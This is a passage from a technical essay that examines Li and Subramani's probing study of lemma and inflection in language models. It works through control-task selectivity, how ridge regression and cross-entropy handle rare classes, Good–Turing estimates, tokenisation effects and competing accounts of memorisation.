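where the exponent is 11,720. About 1,760 labels therefore have no forms at all, and the rest have just under two on average. The largest class is likely to have about eight. Nearly every class is small enough for one column of weights to pick out its forms.

Drawing labels by token frequency makes the classes much less equal in size. A lemma that accounts for 2% of the tokens would give its label to about 234 random forms, whereas a real English lemma has only a handful. A lemma that occurs once in the 54,816 tokens has a probability of about 0.81 of not being used. In the simplified probe with 768 entries, a class of 234 forms adds noise of about 0.55 to every other form's score for that class, so each of those other forms has a roughly 3.5% chance of scoring higher on this class than on its own. One such class has little effect on control accuracy, but several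 would noticeably lower it and so raise lemma selectivity, without any change in the model.

For inflection, the effect could be the opposite, because guessing becomes easier. Singular nouns make up 36.2% of the English data, so if control labels followed token frequency, a probe could score about 0.36 by always choosing the most common label. The linear probe's control accuracy at the last layer of DeBERTa-v3-Large is only 0.274. Similarly, about 62% of the words in the Chinese inflection test are singular, but the control accuracy at the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B is 0.505. Both figures suggest that Li and Subramani more likely drew the control labels with equal probability than matched them to token frequencies.

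This has a measurable effect on their results. DeBERTa's inflection selectivity at the last layer is 0.681, the highest in the English tables for a linear probe. With labels drawn by frequency, always choosing the commonest one would have reduced it to about 0.60. The same change would probably have increased lemma selectivity, so the choice of distribution can widen or narrow the gap between the two properties. (A later section describes controls that match frequency more carefully.)

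### The 64-unit hidden layer

People usually describe the network probe as the more powerful of the two designs. For inflection this is true, but for lemmas it has far fewer weights than the linear probe. It first reduces each vector to 64 numbers and then computes all class scores from those. On BERT-Base, the first step takes 49,152 weights. The second takes only 512 with eight classes, but about 502,000 with 7,848. These are the results halfway through BERT-Base:

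| Task and probe | Weights | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection, linear | 6,144 | 0.977 | 0.421 | 0.556 |
| Inflection, network | 49,664 | 0.983 | 0.567 | 0.416 |
| Lemma, linear | 6,027,264 | 0.665 | 0.531 | 0.134 |
| Lemma, network | 551,424 | 0.808 | 0.739 | 0.069 |

The inflection results resemble what Hewitt and Liang found for parts of speech. The network has eight times as many weights as the linear probe, gains less than a point in accuracy, and memorises many more random labels. For lemmas, the network has only one eleventh of the linear probe's weights but still does better on both tasks.

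Having only 64 hidden units restricts which scores the network can produce. The scores of all test words form a table with one row per word and one column per lemma. Each entry is a weighted sum of that word's 64 hidden-unit values, so the rank of the table, which is the number of columns that can vary independently, is at most 64. For the linear probe on BERT-Base, the rank can be as high as 768. Language-model researchers call this kind of restriction the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns scores into probabilities. The 64-unit limit has no effect with eight classes, because a table with eight columns can't have a rank above eight.

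A low rank reduces the margin between the right lemma and the others, although any lemma can still get the highest score, as the example of points on a circle shows. Suppose each of 7,848 forms has its own class and the vectors point in random directions. If the right class scores 1, the best wrong class typically scores about 0.14 in 768 dimensions and about 0.48 in 64. With 64 dimensions, a smaller change in a word's vector from one sentence to the next is therefore enough to produce a wrong answer. Related forms can share a direction if they have the same lemma, but random labels don't allow this, so we might expect a tight bottleneck to hurt the control task more and increase selectivity.

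On BERT-Base, the network probe is instead less selective than the linear one, probably because the two were trained differently. Li and Subramani fitted the linear probe with ridge regression, which minimises the error on every 0 and 1 in the label matrix. A lemma with five training examples has five ones in its column and more than 38,000 zeros, so the zeros dominate the fit. The network was trained with cross-entropy, which favours giving the right class a high probability relative to the others. Cross-entropy is better suited to a task with thousands of rare classes, whether the labels are real or random. Hewitt and Liang trained their linear and network probes in the same way, so their comparison doesn't have this problem.

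Li and Subramani use the linear separability gap, the difference in selectivity between the network and the linear probe, to judge whether the network finds more linguistic structure or merely memorises more. The gap is usually negative for English lemmas, and they conclude that the network's extra accuracy often comes from memorisation enabled by its additional capacity. But for lemmas the network has fewer weights and a lower rank than the linear probe. The gap combines the effects of the hidden layer, the bottleneck and the training method, which the published results can't separate. Sometimes the network may have failed to train. At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, its lemma accuracy is only 7.5%, while the linear probe reaches 53% on the same vectors.

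In Turkish, the gap is often positive for lemmas, which Li and Subramani take to mean that a network can extract selective signal that a linear probe misses. But the network's advantage can again come from a lower control score, as it did with Goldfish's Turkish model. Halfway through Qwen2.5-7B, the network scores lower than the linear probe on lemmas (0.639 against 0.878), and the difference is even larger on the control task (0.511 against 0.875).

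## How rare classes lower accuracy

Selectivity also depends on the probe's accuracy on the real labels, and the probe has very few examples of most lemmas to learn from. Li and Subramani train on 70% of their 54,816 English tokens, or about 38,400, which is an average of 4.9 for each of the 7,848 lemmas. The superlative, the rarest of their eight inflection classes, has about 200.

Few lemmas have close to the average number of training tokens. If the counts followed Zipf's law exactly, the most frequent lemma would have about 4,000 training tokens and the median lemma would have one. Only about 800 lemmas, a tenth of the total, would have five or more. The real counts are probably less skewed at the top, because the corpus covers nouns, verbs and adjectives, not words such as "the".

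### Lemmas missing from the training text

A probe can't name a lemma that never occurred in training. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, predicts how often this will happen from the training counts alone. If N₁ lemmas occur exactly once among N training tokens, the share of new tokens whose lemma is missing from the training text is about

N₁ / N.

To see why, we can remove one training token at random and treat it as a new token. Its lemma is missing from the remaining text only if the lemma occurred just once, which is true for N₁ of the N tokens.

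If counts followed Zipf's law exactly, about 2,200 of the 7,848 lemmas would occur only once in training. The estimate would then be 2,200 / 38,400, or 5.7%, so no probe could be more than 94.3% accurate.

The same method gives an estimate of the selectivity ceiling. Under the same assumption, about 3,200 of the 11,720 word forms would occur once, so about 8.4% of new tokens would have an unseen form. Unseen lemmas account for 5.7 points of this. The ceiling is the other 2.7 points, which come from new forms of known lemmas. Before training any probe, a researcher can therefore estimate the selectivity to expect from perfect memory and perfect generalisation by subtracting the number of lemmas seen once from the number of forms seen once and dividing by N.

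The estimate assumes that training and test tokens are sampled in the same way from the same source. Words tend to recur within a document, so a test set taken from other documents will contain more new lemmas than N₁/N predicts.

The estimate of 94.3% from Zipf's law can also be used to check published results. The linear probe on Pythia's embeddings has a lemma accuracy of 98.0%, which is well above the estimate. The estimate is only approximate, but the likely reason for the gap is that the English test words, like the Turkish ones, include fewer rare lemmas than a random sample would. The lemma error tables list 3,057 items, while a fifth of the English corpus is 10,963 tokens. Lemma accuracy on all the words of the corpus would probably be lower than the published figures.

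### Why ridge regression favours frequent lemmas

Rare lemmas that do occur in training are at a disadvantage too, and the ridge formula shows how. Multiplying Xᵀ by lemma c's column in the label matrix Y adds up the vectors of that lemma's examples. The sum equals n_c·μ_c, where n_c is the number of examples and μ_c is their mean vector. The weights for lemma c are therefore

w_c = n_c (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ μ_c.

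So the number of examples multiplies the weights directly. But XᵀX also grows with the number of examples, and its inverse can cancel the factor. Suppose each lemma has one fixed vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all other lemmas. The inverse then divides μ_c by n_c + λ, and the lemma's score on its own vector is

n_c / (n_c + λ).

With λ = 0.01, the correct lemma scores 0.990 if it has one example and 0.99999 if it has 1,000. Every wrong lemma scores zero, so frequency has almost no effect.

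However, a space of d dimensions has room for only d vectors at right angles to each other. With 7,848 lemmas and 768 or even 4,096 dimensions, some vectors must overlap, so the cancellation is incomplete.

Two dimensions and three lemmas are enough to show the result. Let "time" have the vector (1, 0) and "year" the vector (0, 1), with 100 training examples each. A third lemma, "epoch", has the vector (0.6, 0.8), which is distinct from both. If "epoch" has m examples and λ is negligible, the scores for its vector are 60/(100 + m) for "time", 80/(100 + m) for "year" and m/(100 + m) for "epoch":

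| Examples of "epoch" | Score for "time" | Score for "year" | Score for "epoch" | Probe's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.792 | 0.010 | year |
| 50 | 0.400 | 0.533 | 0.333 | year |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.500 | epoch |

The probe misclassifies "epoch" until there are more than 80 examples of it, even though every example has the same vector and no other lemma shares that vector. Ridge regression minimises the total squared error. Weights that give "epoch" a high score on its own vector also give it a positive score on at least one of the other two vectors, where the target is 0. With one example of "epoch" and 200 of the others, the total error is smallest when the weights give "epoch" a low score even on its own vector.

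In a real probe the overlaps are spread over many dimensions, but a similar limit applies. If a lemma has a single training example x, its score on that example is xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x. The sum of this quantity over all training examples can't exceed d, the number of entries in each vector. With 38,400 examples, the average is therefore at most 0.02 for vectors with 768 entries and 0.11 for vectors with 4,096, while the target is 1. Rare words may score above this average if their vectors point in unusual directions, but a frequent lemma with a somewhat similar vector can easily score more than 0.02.

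The bias can raise selectivity as well as lower accuracy. If "jumped" is rare but its vector is similar to the vector for "jump", examples of "jump" can make up for the shortage in the lemma task but not in the control task. This may be one reason the linear probe is often more selective for English lemmas than the network, though Li and Subramani trained the two differently.

### What changes with cross-entropy

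Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability a probe gives the right class. Each example affects the weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the target. If the probe labels the vector of "epoch" as "year", this gap is close to 1 and stays large until the probe corrects the mistake. Once the probe gives "epoch" a probability near zero on the 200 examples of "time" and "year", those examples hardly affect the weights for "epoch".

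In the two-dimensional example, a probe can use each lemma's own vector, multiplied by a large number, as the weights for that lemma. It then gets all three lemmas right, and the loss approaches zero as the number grows, whether "epoch" has one example or 100. In practice, weight decay and early stopping limit this growth. Li and Subramani used both, so some preference for frequent lemmas will remain. This preference helps when two lemmas have the same vector, because guessing the more frequent one gives higher accuracy.

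The published inflection results allow a rough test. If the ridge bias matters, superlatives should suffer from it, and they should gain more than other classes from a probe trained with cross-entropy. There are only eight inflection classes, but each contains many word forms, and in short vectors the forms overlap. The gain should also shrink as vectors get longer. These are the accuracies on superlatives, averaged over layers:

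| Model | Entries per vector | Linear probe (ridge) | Network (cross-entropy) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base | 768 | 0.759 | 0.939 | 0.180 |
| BERT-Large | 1,024 | 0.768 | 0.931 | 0.163 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 1,024 | 0.706 | 0.867 | 0.161 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.688 | 0.736 | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 0.074 |
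| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.907 | 0.886 | −0.021 |

(The table omits GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL because their published network results are identical in all eight categories, which looks like a copying error.)

Both predictions hold fairly well. On BERT-Base, the network gains 18 points on superlatives and only 0.3 points on singular nouns, the most frequent class. The gain is largest for the shortest vectors and disappears for the longest. The pattern also appears in German within one model family: the network gains 17 points on superlatives with Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.657 to 0.831) and 4 points with the 7B model (0.826 to 0.868), whose vectors are more than twice as long.

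Each test set has only 52 superlatives, so 18 points is about nine words. The network also has a hidden layer, and larger models may encode superlatives in a way that suits a linear probe better. Training a linear probe with cross-entropy on the same vectors would distinguish between these explanations.

The Turkish lemma results suggest that training with cross-entropy doesn't always prevent rare classes from lowering accuracy. The Turkish treebank leaves about 14,600 training tokens for 3,776 lemmas, an average of 3.9 each. On Goldfish's Turkish model, the linear probe gets 92.9% of nouns right, averaged over layers, and the network only 38.6%. With so few examples, the network may have stopped training before it learned most of the lemmas, or its 64 hidden units may have been too few.

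### What the error tables can show

In their error analysis, Li and Subramani report that accuracy is higher for words and categories that occur more often in training. The effect is stronger for lemmas than for inflection, and rare words are consistently the hardest. We would expect this from the ridge formula and the Good–Turing estimate. But they give no correlation coefficient, and their supporting tables group lemmas by part of speech.

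Those tables are not suited to the purpose. The English one lists 1,739 nouns, 641 verbs, 641 adjectives and 23 adverbs, plus one pronoun, one preposition, one conjunction and one interjection. Li and Subramani attribute the low accuracy on pronouns and prepositions to limited training examples. With one test item per category, accuracy says almost nothing about the category. (Even the count of one can't be right throughout, since a single answer per layer could not average 0.292 over the layers of BERT-Base, as the pronoun result does.)

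The larger categories don't follow the claimed order either. Both probes are more accurate on verbs than on nouns for every English model in the tables, although the corpus has more noun tokens (27,111) than verb tokens (17,093). Accuracy is also higher on adverbs, which have 23 test items, than on nouns.

The relevant frequency for a probe is the number of examples per lemma, and a category can be common because it contains many rare lemmas. If the table counts distinct lemmas, the corpus has about 27 verb tokens per tested verb lemma, compared with 16 for nouns and 17 for adjectives. Accuracy would then follow frequency quite well, since accuracy is highest for verbs and the linear probe's results for nouns and adjectives are close. If the table counts tokens, this calculation doesn't apply.

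The linear probe is more accurate on nouns than on verbs for every model in Russian and for all but one in French. Russian and French verbs have many forms, so each form may have fewer examples even when the lemma is common. These tables don't separate the effects of frequency, number of forms and part of speech. Reporting accuracy for lemmas grouped by their number of training examples would show the effect of frequency directly.

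### Accuracy and macro-F1

Overall accuracy can also hide poor results on rare lemmas because it gives every token the same weight. Macro-F1 weights classes equally by taking the average of their F1 scores. The F1 score for a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's tokens that the probe labels correctly.

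A test text might contain 900 tokens of one frequent lemma and one token each of 100 rare lemmas. If a probe correctly labels all 900 and 20 of the rare tokens, and labels the other 80 as the frequent lemma, its accuracy is 920/1,000, or 92%. The frequent lemma has an F1 of 0.96, 20 rare lemmas have an F1 of 1, and 80 have an F1 of 0. Macro-F1 is therefore (0.96 + 20)/101, or about 0.21.

Li and Subramani name both accuracy and macro-F1 as their measures, but their results tables contain only accuracy. A macro-F1 for lemmas would need careful handling, because the 3,057 items in their lemma test can cover at most 3,057 of the 7,848 lemmas. If the calculation counts absent lemmas as zeros, macro-F1 can't exceed 0.39, however good the probe is. If it leaves them out, many of the remaining lemmas have a single test token, so their recall is either 0 or 1 and the average depends heavily on chance.

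Calculating selectivity from macro-F1 doesn't make the two tasks' scores directly comparable either. The control task's classes contain different word forms in different numbers, so the two averages would weight the words differently.

### More classes or rarer classes

In a corpus of fixed size, dividing the tokens among more lemmas leaves fewer examples for each. This makes it hard to tell whether a probe fails because it has too many candidates or too little training data. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) separates these causes by giving every class the same number of training examples, so only the number of classes changes. The paper aims to predict, for example, how a face-recognition system tested on a small group of people would perform on a larger one.

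Take a test example, and let u be the probability that its right class scores higher than a wrong class picked at random. With k classes there are k − 1 rivals. If these are independent draws, the right class scores higher than all of them with probability uᵏ⁻¹. Averaging over test examples gives the expected accuracy, which Zheng and colleagues write as

1 − (k − 1) ∫ D(u) uᵏ⁻² du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and D(u) is the share of test examples whose probability is at most u. D doesn't depend on k, so a researcher who can estimate it from a small set of classes can predict accuracy on a larger one.

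Small differences in u matter a lot when k is large. If u were 0.999 for every example, accuracy would be 99.3% with eight classes and 0.04% with 7,848. Yet a quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, the linear lemma probe has an accuracy of 0.983 on Chinese, which has 11,184 lemmas. If u were the same for every example, it would have to be about 0.9999985 to give that accuracy. So the large number of candidates does very little harm for the words in that test. The test may largely leave out lemmas with one or two examples, so we can't infer how the probe would do on those.

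Zheng and colleagues also give a way to reduce the number of classes without training another probe. Rank all the lemmas by their score for a test word. If one wrong lemma ranks above the right one among 7,848, the right one would win in 99.9% of random sets of eight lemmas that include it, because the single rival is nearly always absent. If 99 wrong lemmas rank above it, it would still win in about 91% of such sets. Averaging these shares over the test words gives the expected accuracy with eight candidates. The number of training examples per lemma stays as it was, so a remaining difference between frequent and rare lemmas can't result from the length of the candidate list. (A later section describes tests that balance the classes themselves.)

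The method is exact only when each class's score depends on that class's training examples alone. The simplified probe that adds up vectors meets this condition. Zheng and colleagues list multiclass logistic regression and multilayer networks among the classifiers that don't. Ridge regression doesn't either, because XᵀX is computed from the examples of every lemma. For such classifiers, the calculation describes the existing probe choosing from a shorter list of candidates, and a probe trained only on those eight lemmas could do better or worse.

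Unequal class frequencies are a harder problem, which an earlier preprint on the same question, *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016), leaves to future work. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) expresses expected accuracy through a curve that records how each data point's correct class compares with the other classes. This too describes competition between scores, but the scores for lemmas also get worse with fewer examples. A prediction from frequent lemmas alone would therefore be too optimistic about rare ones.

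### Words that are rare in pretraining

A rare word might also be hard to probe because the language model's training data contained too few examples of it. This would be a limitation of the model, separate from the shortage of probe examples in the treebank. Words that are rare in the treebank tend to be rare in the training data too, but the two datasets differ greatly in scale.

A lemma that occurs once among 54,816 treebank tokens would, at the same rate, occur about 3,600 times in the 200 million tokens used to train each Goldfish model and about 5 million times in Pythia's 300 billion. These estimates are too high because the treebank count leaves out function words and lemmas seen once are usually rarer than that single occurrence suggests. But even a lemma a hundred times rarer would occur dozens of times in Goldfish's training text and tens of thousands of times in Pythia's. A probe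 has at most one example of such a lemma, so for most of these lemmas it has far fewer examples to learn from than the model had.

Rarity in pretraining should also lower accuracy most on new forms of known lemmas, and much less on forms the probe has already seen. Before training, a model's embeddings are random vectors, which are easy to tell apart, so a probe can memorise the lemma of a single-piece word even if the model has learned nothing about it. But the model can learn that "epochs" behaves like "epoch" only from text.

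The overall figures fit this reasoning but can't establish it. On English embeddings, the network probe's lemma accuracy is 0.952 for Goldfish and 0.913 for Qwen2.5-7B, which trained on 18 trillion tokens, 90,000 times as many as Goldfish. Li and Subramani found that lemma accuracy peaks early in OLMo-2's pretraining and then declines, and the same happens in Pythia. If lack of exposure were the main obstacle, accuracy should keep rising with more training. But we can learn little about the rarest words from averages over all tested words, and the models also differ in tokeniser and size.

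A direct test would compare lemmas that have the same number of examples in the treebank but different frequencies in the model's training text. The training data of Pythia and OLMo is public, so researchers can count those frequencies. If accuracy rose with pretraining frequency, the probe's shortage of examples could not explain the rise.

### Words split into pieces

Tokenisers keep common words whole and split many rarer ones, so rare words have another disadvantage when the probe receives only the last piece. The low lemma accuracy for Russian in Qwen2.5's embeddings is an example. A shortage of training examples can't explain it, as a comparison of linear probes on the same treebanks shows:

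| Language | Goldfish, embedding layer | Qwen2.5-7B, embedding layer | Qwen2.5-7B, one quarter through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 0.972 | 0.883 | 0.983 |
| French | 0.888 | 0.541 | 0.943 |
| German | 0.886 | 0.480 | 0.942 |
| Russian | 0.896 | 0.315 | 0.960 |
| Turkish | 0.978 | 0.531 | 0.974 |

Within each row, all three columns use the same lemmas and the same number of examples, yet Russian accuracy triples within Qwen2.5-7B. Goldfish's Russian model, whose tokeniser was built only for Russian, reaches 0.896 without context. The low accuracy in Qwen's embeddings therefore comes mostly from how its tokeniser splits the words.

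Splitting words into pieces lowers accuracy less for inflection than for lemmas. The linear probe predicts inflection with an accuracy of 0.850 on the same Russian embeddings from Qwen2.5-7B. The last piece of a Russian word often contains the ending, which expresses number, case or tense, while the part that identifies the lemma comes earlier. Using the last piece therefore favours inflection over lemmas in the embedding layer, whatever the model has learned about either.

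The effect of splitting is harder to see in English. Pythia's tokeniser splits 39.1% of the words and DeBERTa's splits 2.2%, but the network probe's lemma accuracy is higher on Pythia's embeddings (0.976) than on DeBERTa's (0.920). Other differences between the models evidently matter more here. Li and Subramani acknowledge that using the last piece of a split word may not be the best choice for every model. Reporting accuracy separately for whole and split words, with the same number of training examples per lemma in both groups, would show how much of the apparent effect of rarity is due to splitting.

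## What memorisation can mean here

The first version of Li and Subramani's paper, from June 2025, concluded that models "primarily memorize lexical relationships, but learn generalizable patterns for inflection". (The later version allows that the number of lemmas and their frequencies could explain part of the difference.) "Memorise" could mean several things in that sentence:

- The probe has stored a table with a label for each word form.
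- The language model stores each word as a separate item and doesn't relate "walked" to "walk".
- The link between a word and its identity is arbitrary in the language, so anyone who learns it has to learn it word by word.

These are claims about a classifier, a language model and a language, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

### From the probe to the model

The control task tests whether the probe can store a table of words and their labels. A probe that gives 98% of the tested words their correct random labels must have stored those labels, because it had no other way to find them. But this doesn't show that it also used a table on the lemma task, where it could have learned a feature that "house" and "houses" share. For word forms that occur in training, both methods give the same answers.

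Li and Subramani introduce selectivity as a measure of whether the classifier extracts linguistic information or just memorises, but in the June 2025 conclusion they attribute the memorising to the models. To test this step from classifier to model, we can imagine two models that store words in opposite ways. A systematic model builds each vector by adding a lemma vector and an inflection vector, so the vector for "walked" is the sum of one for "walk" and one for the past tense. An itemised model gives every word form its own vector, at right angles to all the others. Suppose that the lemma and inflection vectors have length 1 and are also at right angles to one another, and that every form gets a different control label.

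On the systematic model, a linear probe can use the vector of "walked" as the weights for its control label. "Walked" then scores 2 on that label, "walk" and "jumped" score 1 because each shares one component with "walked", and "jump" scores 0. Every known form scores highest on its own label, so the probe classifies them all correctly. For the lemma task, the probe can use the lemma vectors as weights, which also works for new forms. On the itemised model, the probe classifies every known form correctly on both tasks but gets all new forms wrong.

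The systematic model therefore reaches the selectivity ceiling, and the itemised model has a selectivity of zero. On Pythia's embeddings, where new forms of known lemmas make up at most 1.8% of the tested English words, their selectivities would differ by at most 1.8 points. We should expect near-zero selectivity from either model when the probe can memorise this well, so a near-zero result can't show that a model stores words item by item.

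Selectivity is more informative when the probe can't store every control label, because similar vectors then make lemmas easier to learn than random labels. But selectivity in that case is mostly evidence against the probe memorising each word's label separately. The selectivity of 0.131 for English in the later layers of Qwen2.5-7B would be harder to explain if the vectors of "house" and "houses" were unrelated.

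### How much of the lemma task is arbitrary

Nothing about other words tells a probe which class "epoch" belongs to, so it needs at least one example of each lemma. Once it has seen "epoch", though, the plural "epochs" follows a rule. (Irregular forms such as "went", from "go", are an exception.)

In the English treebank, setting aside one form for each of the 7,848 lemmas leaves 3,872 forms (33%) that a probe could in principle infer from another form. The share is about 65% in Russian and under 0.5% (53 forms) in Chinese. For English inflection, a probe could in principle need only one example of each of the eight categories.

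So the lemma task requires a great deal of memorisation, and in Chinese it requires almost nothing else. Anyone can work this out from the annotated corpus without running a language model. It would be equally true for a model that relates word forms perfectly, or for a person learning the language.

### The case for the memorisation reading

The best argument for the June 2025 conclusion starts from the fact that a language model can apply what it has learned about the past tense to thousands of verbs, but has to learn what each verb means separately. Li and Subramani compare their results with a finding from cognitive science that people need to store far less information for grammar than for word meanings. If lexical identity has to be learned word by word and inflection follows rules, we would expect probes to find more shared structure for inflection.

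The argument is also right that if a probe does as well on random labels as on lemmas, its accuracy gives no evidence of structure beyond the identity of each word form. Anyone who claims that the model groups "walk" with "walked" therefore needs other evidence. The method can detect structure in the same vectors, since Li and Subramani report selectivities of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection.

Their strongest evidence may come from a separate experiment on attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions in the text. In the middle layers, probes on the heads' outputs found the right lemma for only about 20% to 40% of words, and selectivity was still near zero. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because the probes were far from memorising everything. If related forms had similar vectors there, lemmas should have been easier to learn than random labels.

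However, a head's output is only one contribution to a word's vector. Probes on the full vector had higher lemma selectivity, so the model may encode the relation between word forms elsewhere. The comparison with inflection is also weaker than it looks, because eight random labels are harder for a linear probe to memorise than thousands. In the early layers, where lemma accuracy is highest, the lack of evidence for structure is only weak evidence against it, because the test had very little chance of detecting structure there.

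### Control accuracy measures word identity

The main objection to using selectivity for lemmas is that a probe can apply a memorised control label only if it can identify the word form from the vector. A control accuracy of 98% with thousands of random labels therefore shows that the probe can identify the word form from the vector almost perfectly.

Hewitt and Liang's experiments support this interpretation. They passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained network, which mixed context into the vectors but had learned nothing from it. Using the same linear probe design, they found control accuracy of 75.7% on these vectors, 71.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 65.2% on its second. The probe had the same capacity each time, so the difference must come from how easily it could read word identity from the vectors.

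A word's form nearly always determines its lemma, so subtracting control accuracy from lemma accuracy removes most of what the researcher set out to measure. The difference measures how much easier it is to find the lemma than the exact form. It can show whether related forms have similar vectors, but not whether the model encodes lexical identity. If both accuracies are 98%, the difference is zero even though the model encodes lexical identity very well.

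Hewitt and Liang also found near-zero selectivity on a task unrelated to naming words, in which probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, a random choice for each word form determined whether all its tokens pointed to themselves, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A network with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7 points. A simpler probe was more selective (6.6 points) but less accurate (89.0%). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the simpler probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure, and did not conclude that ELMo had memorised its grammar.

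### A prompting probe on trained and random models

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested directly whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. Instead of training a classifier on the vectors, they trained a prompt of 200 vectors and placed it before the sentence. The prompt steers GPT-2 into producing the part-of-speech label itself, while GPT-2's own weights stay fixed. They compared this with two ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. These are the results in per cent:

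| GPT-2 | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | Network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random | Prompt | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random | Network | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The prompt learns very little without the trained model. On the random model, it scores barely higher than always choosing the most common label, which gives 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control. Yet on the trained model it has the lowest selectivity, which would normally suggest that the prompt learns most of the task itself. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe.

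The prompt is an extreme case because it works through GPT-2's own layers, so randomising the weights disables the probe along with the vectors. The linear probe's drop from 48.75% to 35.76% is better evidence about the probes used in lemma studies. Control accuracy changed with the vectors both in this experiment and in the one on ELMo, but in opposite directions. Training made random labels easier to learn here, whereas ELMo's trained layers made them harder to learn than the untrained network did. This may be because the untrained network still received trained word embeddings, while Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2.

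### The information-theoretic critique

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction that motivates control tasks. They measure what a vector R reveals about a label T by their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after. On average, a probe's cross-entropy can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy means that the vectors encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy".

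Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it gets only one control label, so the control removes the ambiguity of real language. The best solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the training label for a known form and the most frequent label for any other. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. They ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, since knowing a language also depends on it, most obviously in learning words. The objection is even stronger for lemmas than for parts of speech, because when nearly all test words are known forms with one lemma each, a lookup table is also close to the best solution for the real task.

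Mutual information can't show how a model stores words, though. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if every token in every sentence has a unique vector, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence itself. By this standard, a model could encode lemmas perfectly whether it stored them systematically or item by item. Their alternative to control tasks measures how much information the vectors add about the labels beyond what the word form gives. That gain would also be near zero for lemmas, because the form leaves little uncertainty about the lemma.

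They accept that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information, but leave defining that ease to future work. Their results show how much a limited training set can distort the estimates. On Turkish parts of speech, with 37,769 training tokens and 13 tags, BERT's vectors appeared to contain 0.13 bits less information than a fixed vector for each word form, although in theory they can't contain less. Lemma probes have thousands of classes and far fewer examples of each.

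Hewitt and Liang's paper already contains a partial reply to both critiques. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill, and say that accuracy reflects the probe and the representation together. On this view, we would expect control accuracy to change with the vectors. They also write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. This is true of the random labels, but not of the word identity that the probe needs to apply them. Selectivity survives Li and colleagues' objection if it describes the probe and the representation together, but the June 2025 conclusion does not, because it attributes the result to the model alone.

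### Why rare classes require memorisation

The June 2025 conclusion also contrasts memorising with learning patterns that generalise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that when many kinds of example are rare, a learner has to memorise in order to do well on new data. He defines memorisation for one training example at a time, as the difference between two probabilities:

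mem = P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it).

If the difference (mem) is large, for instance above 0.5, the learner has memorised the example's label. Memorising in this sense differs from storing a table. A probe might label "houses" from a table, but if it has 20 training examples of that form, removing one hardly changes its prediction, so mem is close to zero. If "epoch" occurs once and no other form of its lemma occurs, the probe can label it correctly only by memorising it, and mem is 1. If "epochs" is also in the training text and the probe can infer the lemma from it, mem is close to zero.

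Feldman's theory describes data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of different species seen from different angles. It makes four main assumptions:

1. The frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail, so many of them are rare.
2. The learner doesn't know in advance which subpopulations are the rare ones.
3. For many subpopulations, the learner can't predict the label well before seeing an example.
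4. Fitting one example of a subpopulation helps with other examples of it. Feldman calls this coupling.

When a subpopulation occurs once in the training data, the data don't show whether it is an outlier that will hardly ever return or is common enough to matter. Ignoring all such examples would mean losing the useful ones, so the learner has to fit them all. Feldman proves that each one it fails to fit raises its expected error, relative to the best possible learner, by at least τ₁, the expected frequency of a subpopulation that occurred exactly once. With 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

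Treating each lemma as a subpopulation gives a similar figure for the English treebank. About 2,200 lemmas occur once in training, and under Zipf's law each would account for an expected 1.1 of every 38,400 new tokens. A probe that failed to fit these lemmas would lose about 6.3 points of accuracy, lowering the maximum from 94.3% to about 88%. The loss in Li and Subramani's published results is probably smaller, because their test words seem to include fewer rare lemmas.

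Lemmas fit the assumptions well. Coupling holds when a word's vectors are similar across sentences, so it should be strongest in the early layers. But a probe may be able to predict the label of a form it has not seen if it has seen other forms of the same lemma.

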